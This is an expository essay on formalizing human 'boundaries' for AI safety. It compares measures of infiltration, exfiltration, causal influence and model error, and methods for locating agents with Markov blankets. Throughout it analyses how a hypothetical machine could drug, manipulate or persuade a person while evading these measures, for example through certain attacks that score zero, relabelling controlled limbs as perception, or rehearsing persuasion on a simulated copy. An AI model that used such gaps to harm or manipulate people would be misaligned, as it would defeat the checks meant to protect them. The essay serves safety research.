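$$\sum_{e,\,v'} p(e)\, p(v' \mid \mathrm{do}(e)) \log_2 \frac{p(v' \mid \mathrm{do}(e))}{\sum_{e'} p(e')\, p(v' \mid \mathrm{do}(e'))}.$$

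The numerator is the probability of Ann's next state when someone sets the environment to $e$. The denominator averages that probability over all settings, each weighted by how often it normally occurs. This correctly gives a flow of 1 bit for the implant and 0 for natural mood swings.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) measures the strength of a causal arrow by cutting it like a wire and feeding random values into the loose end. These values occur as often as before but no longer depend on anything else. The arrow's strength is the resulting change in the joint probabilities, measured in bits. For example, if patients choose whether to take a vaccine, cutting the arrow from that choice to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random.

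The two measures can disagree about a machine that reads a person and then reacts. If the analyst also sets the machine's earlier reading of the person's mood by hand, the machine's response is fixed too, and the information flow can drop to 0. *Quantifying causal influences* raises this objection for any cause that copies another. Cutting the wire from the machine to Ann avoids the problem, because random settings break the match between what the machine read and what it does to her. Cutting the wire therefore seems the better test for a machine that watches people closely.

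Neither measure detects the certain attack. Both weight each setting of the environment by how often it occurs, so if the machine always attacks, only one setting has any weight. Ay and Polani also define a yes-or-no condition, *causal independence*, which detects the attack because, like Critch's condition on the decision rule, it covers every setting, even one with a probability of zero.

Repairing the number itself requires something like *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities could produce:

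$$C = \max_{q(e)} I_q(E_t; V_{t+1}).$$

When capacity is measured, the mechanism stays the same, but the analyst may imagine that the machine attacks half the time, so the certain attack scores 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues considered this measure and rejected it for their own purposes. They call mutual information "factual" influence and capacity "potential" influence, and they prefer mutual information partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a good reason when describing a data set, but a much weaker one when protecting people from a machine that may do something nobody has seen before.

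| What the machine does | Infiltration | Information flow | Causal influence | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacks, but could | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacks with probability 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 |
| Attacks on the toss of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks with probability 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 1 |
| Always attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exchanges values with Ann's mood | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
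| Nothing; her mood swings by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a drawback of measuring capacity. Capacity counts every route into Ann, whether or not anyone uses it. A surgeon with a scalpel in a locked drawer has the same capacity to change Ann's inside whether or not the surgeon opens the drawer, so capacity measures how exposed she is, not what anyone has done to her. An AI system that had to keep capacity low would have reason to confiscate the scalpel or lock Ann in a padded room.

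Intervention also requires knowing how each mechanism would respond to combinations of causes that never occur. Janzing and colleagues assume that the analyst knows this, and they note that observational data cannot reveal it. Doctors know how people respond to a familiar sedative, but if only the machine has thought of a method of attack, nobody else knows what it would do to Ann, and nobody can ethically test it on her. Experiments are easier on software, and DeepMind (2022) describes procedures for assessing whether a system contains an agent, based on whether the system adapts when its actions come to influence the world differently.

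Researchers have not settled on a single measure. In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, Ay (2021) proposes another version of mutual information and argues that many failures come from conditioning on information that does not belong to the channel in question.

### Whose probabilities count

Somebody has to supply $\phi$. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) distinguishes inference with a model, which a scientist carries out to describe a system, from inference within a model, which the system itself carries out. It argues that the success of the mathematics doesn't justify inferring the second from the first. Infiltration, as Critch defines it, belongs with the first because it describes Ann as some observer models her, and the result depends on the observer.

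Measuring infiltration by physical chance can miss attacks by predictable machines, even though physical chance looks like the most objective choice. Engineers build computers to behave predictably. If a machine's program and inputs determine that it will attack Ann, the physical chance of the attack is close to 1 and infiltration is close to 0. In a fully deterministic world with a single fixed starting state, every probability would be 0 or 1, so nothing would count as infiltration.

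The machine's own beliefs are a worse choice, because once it has decided to attack, the attack is no longer uncertain to it. It could also lower its score by deciding earlier or by learning more about Ann. In the extreme case of an observer who knows the value of every variable, all variables are trivially independent, so any set of them is a perfect Markov blanket.

People could instead agree on a reference observer who doesn't know the machine's plans. If this observer always gives an attack a probability of one half, an attack counts as infiltration even when the machine is certain to carry it out. But infiltration is then 1 bit even if the machine leaves Ann alone, since the formula uses the observer's probabilities rather than the machine's actions. Letting the observer learn from experience makes the measure worse, because repeated attacks then count as less infiltration. Laplace's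 rule of succession, a classical formula for predicting the next event in a series, gives a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ attacks in a row. After 98 attacks, the observer expects the next with a probability of 0.99, and infiltration is down to 0.08 bit.

Before different observers can verify a boundary by counting bits, as Critch hopes, they therefore have to agree on whose ignorance to use.

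A more promising approach is to compare what the machine does with a reference action. Janzing and colleagues mention that drug trials have a natural reference, which is not taking the drug, though their own measure treats all values alike. If $e$ is the machine's actual action and $e_0$ the reference, the comparison is

$$\sum_{v'} p(v' \mid \mathrm{do}(e)) \log_2 \frac{p(v' \mid \mathrm{do}(e))}{p(v' \mid \mathrm{do}(e_0))}.$$

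Suppose Ann would stay awake with a probability of 99.9% if the machine did nothing. If the machine is certain to attack her and make her unconscious, the attack scores $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. An unused scalpel scores 0. Both scores are sensible, and the remaining difficulty is choosing the reference action $e_0$. If $e_0$ is to do nothing and the machine runs a ventilator that keeps Ann alive, keeping her alive counts as interference and switching the ventilator off scores 0. The comparison could instead use a fixed model of how Ann normally behaves, but someone would have to build it.

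### Exfiltration and privacy

Exfiltration is the part of the definition that concerns privacy. It excludes information that passes through action, so how information gets out matters more than how much an outsider knows.

Suppose Ben has decided how to vote in a referendum and has told nobody. To someone who knows nothing else about him, yes and no are equally likely. A brain scanner that reads his decision correctly nine times in ten causes about 0.53 bit of exfiltration. A company that has followed his purchases, messages and daily walks for years predicts his vote correctly 99 times in 100. Its records share about 0.92 bit of information with his decision, but the company has caused no exfiltration, because everything it used came out through his actions.

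Drawing the line there can be defended, because people understand one another by drawing conclusions from behaviour, and a rule against all such conclusions would forbid friendship as well as surveillance. But this argument assumes that people know roughly what their actions reveal. Ben chose to take each walk without choosing to reveal his vote, and he may have no idea that a sufficiently capable mind could work it out from his route. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin expects that people would take evasive action if they thought someone could predict them well and they didn't want to be predicted. This suggests they would feel that they were losing something even if nobody had scanned them.

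The measure also becomes less sensitive as the observer learns more. If the company scans Ben's brain after predicting his vote, the scan can add at most about 0.08 bit, because the company's records already contain the rest. A perfect predictor could scan him any number of times with zero exfiltration, because the scans would reveal nothing new. A limit on exfiltration would therefore restrict a stranger more than a machine that had studied Ben all his life.

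### What remains for someone facing an excellent predictor

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin suggests that another agent counts as sovereign for you only while you don't know what is happening inside it. Once you could simulate someone from a detailed brain scan, he says, the idea of a boundary around that person would stop working.

Measures that use the predictor's own probabilities fail when the predictor is certain. If a machine assigns probability 1 to Ann's actual present and future states, her measured infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, whatever the machine does to her. But her causal separation from the machine doesn't depend on its predictions. If nobody touches her, her next thought still comes from her own brain, and changing the machine's records would not change it. If the machine drugs her, changing the drug would change the thought. A test based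 on intervention can distinguish these cases even when the machine predicts both outcomes perfectly, so being predictable may take away Ann's privacy but doesn't by itself mean she has lost control of herself.

Dalrymple's answer in the same dialogue concerns how to treat people, not how to measure them. He suggests a cooperative game in which humans count as players, even if the AI system models them well enough to see them as NPCs, the computer-controlled characters in a video game. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this direction. Its advantage is that a person's standing would not shrink as the system's model of her improved.

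Garrabrant connects boundaries with privacy and free will. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he notes that the physical division of the world into objects isn't enough to define an organism's boundaries when its environment is predicting it. An accurate prediction of Ann is a part of her environment that matches what is inside her, however far away the computer making the prediction is. He prefers to define independence by what is possible rather than what is probable. In the simplest case, with nothing between inside and outside, the two are independent if every state of one can occur with every state of the other.

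That definition closes the certainty gap, provided that restraint counts as possible even for a machine that always attacks. For prediction, its result changes abruptly over a difference that Ann would hardly notice. A perfect predictor destroys the independence, because the prediction "yes" can never occur together with the answer "no". A predictor that errs once in a million cases preserves it, because every combination remains possible.

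Ann can protect herself to some extent by acting less predictably. If she lets a coin flip choose between two options, a machine that can't see the coin will predict the choice correctly only half the time. But she then gives up making the choice herself, which is a serious loss when it concerns something she cares about.

A predictor gains a further advantage if it can simulate the person. Suppose the machine runs an accurate copy of Ann and tries out 1,000 messages on it, each with an independent 1% chance of persuading her to sign a contract. The chance that at least one works is over 99.99%. These trials don't affect Ann's inside or take anything from it, so they don't count as infiltration or exfiltration. If the copy deserves protection too, it needs its own boundary, since the formulas for Ann treat it as part of her environment. The machine then shows Ann the message that worked,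 which reaches her through her eyes as any other written message would.

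## Finding the person in a physical model of the world

In every calculation so far, someone first specified which parts of the world were Ann. An AI system may have only a model of particles, or a stream of camera images and sensor readings, in which nothing is labeled as Ann. Before the system can measure what crosses her boundary, it has to find her and keep track of her as she moves, eats, sheds skin and ages.

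### Why a fixed set of places cannot follow a person

In November 2023 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets are the wrong tool for finding a person in a physical model of the world. If the model's variables are the physical contents of small regions of space at particular times, a Markov blanket is a set of such regions. Eisenstat argues that if an agent's path depends on what it perceives, no set of regions encloses all of the agent and nothing else.

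*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on a stimulus. Suppose it hops away from whichever side a shadow falls on. Someone drawing a Markov blanket around it must choose in advance which regions will count as the grasshopper after the hop.

| Patches counted as the grasshopper | If it hops left | If it hops right |
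|---|---|---|
| Left only | Correct | Encloses empty air and misses the grasshopper |
| Both | Encloses the grasshopper and some empty air | The same |
| Neither | Misses the grasshopper | The same |

A Markov blanket is defined by the probabilities of everything that might happen, so waiting to see where an object ends up doesn't help. A stone rolling down a known slope isn't a problem, because the regions can follow its path. The difficulty arises with things that respond to their surroundings, which include nearly everything anyone would call an agent.

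The error grows quickly for a person. If Ann walks at 1.4 metres per second, in a minute she could be anywhere within 84 metres of where she is now. A set of regions certain to contain her covers more than two hectares and also contains everyone else on the street.

A modeller could avoid the problem by including one variable for each moment of Ann's life, wherever she is. But as Demski pointed out, anyone who can build that model has already found Ann and doesn't need a blanket to locate her.

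### A boundary that moves with the person

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable, not only a set of the model's basic variables, as long as the inside and the outside are independent given its value. A random variable is a function that assigns a value to every possible state of the world. "The temperature of Ann's skin" is one such function. It depends on the air in her kitchen in some states of the world and on the air at a bus stop in others.

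Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying that the argument had relied on the unnecessary assumption that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Wentworth conceded in turn that the simplest version of the idea lacks a way to specify where the agent is.

Critch's definition already allows the freedom that Wentworth asked for, because its four parts need not be regions of space, so the grasshopper doesn't refute it. But this freedom leaves a huge number of possible divisions to search. A toy world of four bits has 16 possible states. If each of the four parts gets one bit, there are $15!$, or about 1.3 trillion, ways to divide this world, even if divisions that differ only in swapping 0 and 1 count as the same.

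Demski also saw that variables that don't come from a causal model may have no clear causal properties, which Critch needs to distinguish input from output. Suppose one bit records Ann's mood, another records whether a lamp is on, and neither affects the other. Let $V$ be her mood, and let $E$ be 1 when the two bits match and 0 when they don't. This is a legitimate division because $V$ and $E$ together determine both original bits. But changing $V$ while holding $E$ fixed requires switching the lamp. An intervention on "the inside" therefore also changes something in the room, so tests based on intervention no longer show what affects what.

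In the same discussion, a commenter suggested *causal abstraction* as a remedy. It connects a detailed causal model to a simpler one through two maps. One map, $\tau$, turns each detailed state into a simple state. The other, $\omega$, turns each detailed intervention into a simple intervention. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if, for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover,

$$\tau\big(\text{outcome of } i \text{ in the detailed model}\big) = \text{outcome of } \omega(i) \text{ in the simple model},$$

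where the two sides must agree in their probabilities.

For example, in a simple model, warm skin might make Ann feel hot, and feeling hot might make her open a window. A heater, a sunlamp and a bath warm her skin through quite different movements of molecules. If all three make her equally likely to open the window, it is correct to treat them as one intervention, and the model's arrow from skin to feeling has a causal meaning wherever Ann is. If a fever gives her the same skin temperature but she shivers and closes the window, the variable for warm skin covers states with different effects, and the model needs another variable.

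Causal abstraction can restore the difference between input and output, but it only checks a proposed map and doesn't find one. The check also covers only the listed interventions. If an AI system invents a way of disturbing Ann's brain that isn't on the list, the simple model may have no corresponding event.

### Which features are actions and which are perceptions

Garrabrant's objections to Critch concern the next step, how to divide the boundary after finding it. He proposed defining the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing out from the inside, and the passive part as the smallest part that carries all the information flowing in from the environment. Together they cover the whole boundary, but they may overlap, so a feature doesn't have to be classed as only action or only perception. A hand that pushes a table and feels it at the same time would belong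 to both parts.

He also offered a version based on the agent's own point of view, in which the active part is where the agent thinks its interventions happen and the passive part is where it thinks its perceptions happen. Some of the boundary may then be neither active nor passive. Garrabrant withdrew part of his objection when he realised he had been responding to an old draft. He added that by "wrong" he meant only that he wished the model were slightly different.

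An example shows how Critch's answer, the Shapley value, would work. Suppose the light in the room alone accounts for 0.6 bit of the variation in the width of Ann's pupils, her excitement alone accounts for 0.1 bit, and both together account for 1 bit. The light's share is the average of the 0.6 bit it accounts for alone and the 0.9 bit it adds to her excitement, which is 0.75 bit. Her excitement's share is the remaining 0.25 bit. The pupils therefore count as perception.

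The method gives no answer when the two shares are equal. This happens if a feature depends on whether a coin inside Ann matches a coin outside her, because neither coin alone gives any information about the feature.

A more serious problem is that the shares depend on what is currently varying. In steady light, only Ann's excitement changes the width of her pupils, so they become part of her actions. A machine could exploit this. The electrodes that made Ann's hand sign a contract caused infiltration only because her hand counted as part of her actions. But if the electrodes control every movement of the hand, the environment's share of the control is total, and Critch's method reassigns the hand to perception. The environment may act on perception freely, so infiltration falls to 0 even though the machine fully controls her hand. To avoid this, someone has to sort the features by how they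 would behave without the machine and then keep that division fixed.

Garrabrant also thinks it is a mistake to build the inside, the boundary and the environment out of physical nodes. He would rather treat them as features of the world, which is close to Wentworth's view. But he acknowledged that his own framework, Finite Factored Sets, could not yet represent the direction of information flow, so Critch had no better way to express it. He objected to the global clock as well, because he thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about one thing screening off another, as the present screens off the past from the future. A theory of boundaries therefore needs to be especially careful about time, in his view.

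### Whether a blanket is part of the world

Even a blanket that moves correctly may be a feature of someone's model and not of the person. Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the literature inspired by Friston confuses the two. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after Judea Pearl, which are statistical properties of a diagram, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real borders between organisms and their surroundings. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but Friston blankets require additional assumptions about the world, and the philosophical conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions.

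The main example Bruineberg and his colleagues discuss is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift through a fluid and affect one another at short range. Friston recorded which particles influenced which others electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected as the inside. He then identified their Markov blanket, which consists of the particles that affect the eight, the particles the eight affect, and any others that affect that second group. In a picture of the fluid, the blanket looks like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and his colleagues object that Friston left out the mechanical forces between the particles without giving a reason. They also find the membrane unsurprising, since particles that interact only at short range will have their blankets close by.

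A diagram of 20 variables shows more generally that a blanket can be computed only after someone has decided what is inside. If the analyst chooses one variable as the inside, its blanket consists of six others. Choosing one of those six instead gives a different blanket.

This is a smaller problem for protecting people than for explaining life. Courts can enforce a property line once people agree where it runs, even though it isn't a physical feature of the ground either.

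Other critics doubt that living things have suitable blankets at all. Kathryn Nave, a philosopher who published a book on the free energy principle in 2025, argues that organisms constantly rebuild their boundaries from new material, so a fixed set of components cannot be the boundary. Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley object that the idea of a blanket comes from diagrams without loops, whereas living systems act on their surroundings and their surroundings act back on them. This feedback produces widespread correlations between inside and outside, so blankets exist only in special cases.

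Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, defend blankets against both objections. They answer Nave by letting the boundary move through matter. A flame travelling along a fuse keeps its boundary at the point of ignition, although the material there changes all the time. They answer the problem of loops by considering whole histories. If $B$ is the boundary, the condition becomes

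$$P(V_{0:T}, E_{0:T} \mid B_{0:T}) = P(V_{0:T} \mid B_{0:T})\,P(E_{0:T} \mid B_{0:T}),$$

where $0{:}T$ means everything from the first tick to the last. This also deals with the flash that Ann remembers and a camera recorded. A full history of her eyes includes the flash itself, so the recording adds nothing to what an observer already knows about her memory.

Beck and Ramstead say this condition follows when inside and outside don't directly influence each other, but it requires more than that. If a feature of the boundary records whether something inside matches something outside, knowing that feature makes the two informative about each other. The condition holds in Critch's model if inside and outside start out independent given the boundary, because the environment never sets actions directly and the inside never sets perceptions directly. This is a good reason to keep his split between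 actions and perceptions, despite Garrabrant's doubts about how natural it is.

Beck and Ramstead also concede to the critics that a blanket shows only one possible way to partition the world, and that every particle has one at every moment. To choose among partitions, they add a principle of simplicity, which favours the one that gives the most compact description of the whole system. They claim no metaphysical significance for the resulting objects. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which draws on Nave, similarly treats blankets as descriptions of an organisation that already exists on other grounds, and denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent.

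### Programs that search for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) have tried to find agents by experiment. In *Discovering Agents*, they define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe would not behave differently if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. The experimenters then put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this. Left is now the better choice. If the mouse switches, the algorithm draws an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing.

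A further experiment stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the location of the cheese, it had been adapting because of the consequences of its choice, and the algorithm labels that choice a decision. To find out what the mouse wants as an end in itself, the experimenters make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then no longer adapts to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

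Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available response, which people often don't. The method also starts with a list of variables such as "choice" and "position", so someone must already have identified the mouse. The resulting diagram shows who decides what, but it doesn't mark a boundary around anyone's body. People would normally pass the test, but a patient under anaesthetic, who needs protection more than most people, would fail it because she doesn't adapt to anything.

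Beck and Ramstead's program starts with only measurements of many small elements and labels each one, at each moment, as inside, boundary or environment. It alternates between estimating the labels from a simple model of how the three parts behave and using the new labels to improve the model. An element must become part of the boundary before it can move from inside to environment. The researchers ran the program at least ten times on each problem and kept the result that scored best for how well the model explained the data.

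They tested the new program on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks out the ball at the other. An older method for finding static blankets always centred the object on the middle ball. The new program most often labelled the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the resting balls as the environment. Its second most common labelling made the resting balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both labellings are reasonable descriptions of the toy, but a rule that protects an object needs a single one.

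In another simulation, particles gathered into something like a cell. The program could use up to 11 objects and found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. It labeled the membrane as a different object once the membrane grew structures resembling flagella. The program thus distinguishes phases of one individual as readily as separate individuals, so it might label Ann asleep and Ann awake as two objects.

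A related problem is that Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside. By this standard, replacing Ann's brain with a device that produced the same behaviour would change nothing. Beck and Ramstead also say this version of the program, which uses linear approximations, can partition systems sensibly but isn't reliable for prediction.

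Zarncke's program in *Unsupervised agent discovery* looks for agents in unlabelled time series. It removes inactive variables, groups the rest by mutual information, and checks whether each group has a Markov blanket that leaks less information than a set threshold. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts each group's variables into sensory, action and internal variables. Zarncke tested it on simulated agents that follow simple rules.

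The program quickly merged agents that shared resources or interacted in other ways. It also treated several solar panels as one agent because they all responded identically to the sun. Merging agents that interact would be a serious error for people, since a couple who share a home interact all day. Zarncke lists further obstacles, such as unrecorded causes, agents that change during observation, and computation that grows combinatorially with the number of variables. The method also needs data on what happens inside an agent, which nobody has in enough detail for a human being. He says it cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

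Two newer methods each address part of the problem. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) uses Markov blankets to divide a record into periods with different causal structures, which could help with agents that change. Its tests used simulated data and records from monitoring computer systems, with linear relationships and only two or three kinds of period. Moments near a change were hard to assign to a period, and for a person, the moment of losing consciousness may matter most.

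*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends Beck and Ramstead's program for product design. Possati adds requirements that the object must meet, and the program penalises any division that misses a target by more than an allowed margin. Where the data are too weak to determine what kind of boundary an object has, the requirements determine it. A programmer could similarly require that a boundary enclose exactly one human body. That would rule out many absurd answers, but the programmer would then be supplying much of the definition that the program was meant to find.

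None of these methods has located a human being. Ordinary image recognition easily finds people in photographs, but an outline in a picture doesn't show which processes are inside the person, which are actions and which are perceptions. A recogniser trained on examples can also make mistakes on unfamiliar cases, which a capable adversary could produce deliberately.

### Cells, families, nations, and the beginning and end of life

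Even a method that worked perfectly would find too many boundaries. Ann's cells have boundaries, and so does her body. She and the phone that stores some of her memories form a larger system, and she also belongs to a family and a nation. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes blankets nested inside one another, up to social groups and colonies, where each level keeps some autonomy while the larger ones constrain it. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues find that one common type of learning software contains two agents in a detailed diagram and one in a coarser diagram, and both diagrams are accurate.

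Choosing the system with the lowest infiltration doesn't solve this, because the whole world would always score lower than Ann. The whole world has no environment for information to come from, so its infiltration is exactly 0.

The choice of level matters because protecting one level can harm another. A rule that protected every cell would forbid chemotherapy, which kills tumour cells to save the patient. A rule that protected only nations would allow a government to drug its own citizens, since nothing would cross the border. If the boundary enclosed a family, a parent could control a child's mind without crossing it. The individual human body is the sensible default for protecting people, but the reason is moral and does not come from the mathematics.

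Even that default is unclear at the beginning and end of life. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked how a theory could describe a child who has no boundary before conception and perhaps a full one at 10, 15 or 20, or a dying person who loses agency over several years. The commenter suggested asking which boundaries would be effective for a given situation and goal, instead of starting from fixed ones. A reply objected that boundaries are not something people set.

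Critch's formula gives a partial answer for the unborn. A drug in the mother's blood reaches the fetus through the umbilical cord. If the model doesn't count the cord as one of the fetus's senses, the drug causes infiltration when the analyst treats the fetus as a separate system. When the analyst treats mother and fetus as one system, the drug causes no infiltration at that step because it is already inside. After birth the cord no longer connects them, so treating them as two systems is more natural. But the formula measures only how separate they are, not when the child acquires a claim to protection. A patient on a ventilator keeps her claim even though her body depends on a machine.

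A more practical approach might be to start with a person everyone recognises and follow her forward in time. The labels in Beck and Ramstead's program suggest a way to do this, because matter can enter or leave the inside only through the boundary. The system could then keep track of Ann even if she replaced all her skin, lost a limb or fell into a coma. Someone would still have to decide when to start following a person and when to stop, and people disagree about both.

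## Counting a crossing as the failure of a model of the person

Someone who has lived with Ann for years can often tell that something has happened to her without knowing what it was, because she stops acting like herself. Critch and Dalrymple have each proposed a definition of a boundary crossing based on this kind of surprise. They start from a model in which the outside world affects Ann only through her senses, and measure how badly that model predicts what she does next.

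### Critch's description error

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines *description error* as any function that measures how badly a decision rule predicts a person's next inside state and action at a given time step. His only firm requirement is that the error be zero if and only if the rule predicts perfectly.

One is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For true probabilities $P$ and predicted probabilities $r$, the divergence is

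$$D(P \,\|\, r) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{r(x)}.$$

The error is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who trusts the rule instead of knowing the true probabilities. If the rule gives Ben a 50% chance of drinking his water and the real chance is 90%, the error is about 0.53 bit. If he does something to which the rule assigned zero probability, the error is infinite, however trivial the act.

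The other example is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn the predicted distribution into the true one by moving probability between states, where moving it further takes more work. Unlike a count of bits, it can reflect how much an outcome matters. With suitable distances between states, a death scores far higher than a slightly warmer hand. But someone has to choose those distances, and Critch wanted to count bits partly to avoid such judgements.

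He combines the errors over a stretch of time, for example by taking their maximum or average, and calls a rule a good fit if the result is small.

### Breaking people's abstractions

In Part 3b of the same series, Critch applies a similar idea to the models that people have in their own heads. Ann ignores nearly every detail of the world when she makes a decision. Critch represents this with a map, $\mathrm{Abstr}$, from the full state of the world $w$ to a simplified state, and a simplified rule $T'$ for what happens next. If $T$ is the true transition rule, Ann's simplification is useful when

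$$T'(\mathrm{Abstr}(w)) \approx \mathrm{Abstr}(T(w)).$$

In words, simplifying first and then predicting gives about the same result as letting the world run and simplifying afterwards.

When Ann crosses a road, for example, her model may be that cars stop when the light is red. She doesn't need to know anything about brakes or software. If a machine reprograms the cars to respond to a different signal, whether she gets across depends on a detail she could safely ignore before. Critch argues that an AI system that makes such models inaccurate destroys people's ability to choose actions for their effects, and he counts this as a kind of boundary violation.

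He is right that this is a serious loss, but prohibiting it would rule out far too much, including the first cars, which also broke people's models of how to cross a road. The model that fails is Ann's model of the world, and it can fail without anything unusual happening to Ann.

Research on causal abstraction offers ways to measure such failures. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) compares the two routes in the equation above for each kind of intervention and takes the largest discrepancy. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also considers the average discrepancy, because abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, covers only gases in equilibrium. Averaging makes sense in physics, but it would hide an attack on a person, because such attacks are rare.

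*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines error relative to a chosen set of environments and a probability distribution over interventions. An error of zero guarantees agreement only for interventions with nonzero probability. This leaves the same gap as Critch's infiltration, because an attack with probability zero could break the abstraction without raising the measured error.

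### Dalrymple's definition

In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Dalrymple proposes a test that uses a model of the person. For him, a boundary divides up a causal model, not physical space, and that causal model is itself a simplified version of a more detailed one. His definition involves three models:

- a detailed physical model of the world, which shows what would happen with and without a given act;
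- an abstract model of the person, in which influence passes only through perception and action;
- an augmented model with the same parts, in which any part may influence any other.

An act pierces the boundary if it causes the abstract model to predict worse, compared with the best possible augmented model.

The comparison is necessary because people are unpredictable even without interference. If Ann thinks of a random number, both models fail equally, so there is no crossing. If a machine stimulates her brain to make her think of a particular number, the augmented model can predict the number from the machine's state, but the abstract model cannot.

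Dalrymple also requires the act to cause the increase in error. If Ann faints from low blood pressure while a machine is telling her the time, the abstract model may predict badly, but it would have done so even if the machine had said nothing.

By this test, he thinks, ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary and some advertising might.

### How the two definitions are related

The link between Dalrymple's test and infiltration takes only a few lines to derive, though neither he nor Critch derives it in these posts. Let $x = (v,a,p)$ be Ann's present state, $x' = (v',a')$ her next inside state and action, $e$ the environment, and $q(x' \mid x)$ the abstract model's prediction. Suppose that errors are measured logarithmically, so that an outcome to which a model gave probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. The best augmented model then predicts with the true probabilities $P(x' \mid x,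 e)$. The average gap between the two models is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x' \mid x, e)}{q(x' \mid x)}\right].$$

Multiplying and dividing by $P(x' \mid x)$ splits this into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{I(X'; E \mid X)}_{\text{infiltration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big)}_{\text{divergence from the model}}.$$

Refitting the abstract model to predict as well as possible from $x$ alone makes $q(x' \mid x) = P(x' \mid x)$, so the divergence disappears and the gap equals the infiltration at that tick. If $q$ stays fixed, the gap also includes how far Ann's actual behaviour departs from the model's predictions, so infiltration never exceeds the gap. When the two use the same variables, the gap also equals Critch's description error in its Kullback–Leibler form, so a good fit guarantees low infiltration, as he says.

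The result for the refitted model is already known. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) show that conditional mutual information measures how much an extra piece of information improves the best prediction under logarithmic error. They also argue for this kind of error on the grounds that compressing the thing to be predicted, without losing anything relevant, shouldn't make the extra information look more valuable. If there are at least three possible outcomes, only this measure meets that requirement, apart from the choice of unit. Other measures also meet it when there are only two outcomes, such as awake and unconscious.

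Dalrymple's comment doesn't specify whether the abstract model stays fixed or someone refits it, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a fixed model gives Ann a 10% chance of accepting an offer of some kind. A machine then presents the offer with a new stimulus, carefully designed pictures and sounds, that raises the chance to 90%. Infiltration is 0, because the stimulus reaches her through her senses and the environment adds nothing to what her perceptions already show. But the gap is

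$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 2.5 \text{ bits}.$$

A fixed model also detects an attack that is certain to happen, which infiltration misses. If the model gave Ann a 0.1% chance of losing consciousness and the machine is certain to knock her out, the gap is about 10 bits. The comparison with doing nothing gives the same score, but here the reference is the model.

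| What the machine does | Infiltration (bits) | Divergence from the fixed model (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Ann alone | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Attacks with probability 0.001 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Attacks on the toss of a coin | 1 | 3.98 | 4.98 |
| Always attacks | 0 | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| Shows her the new stimulus | 0 | 2.54 | 2.54 |

The second row shows that rare attacks still score low when the analyst averages over whether the machine attacks. Dalrymple's wording avoids this because he asks what a particular act causes. When the machine does attack, which happens one time in a thousand, the attack widens the gap by about 10 bits.

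His simplified model can miss infiltration, though. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the well-known result that processing a signal cannot add information to it, so a coarse description of Ann's surroundings can never show more infiltration than a complete one. If the machine uses ultrasound and the model has no variable for ultrasound, even the augmented model can't connect the sound with what happens to her. A fixed model can still show that her behaviour has changed, but not why.

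### A withheld cure, free food and a bad trade

The commenter who asked about distracting speech and houses enclosed in concrete also asked about three cases in which nobody forces anything on anyone.

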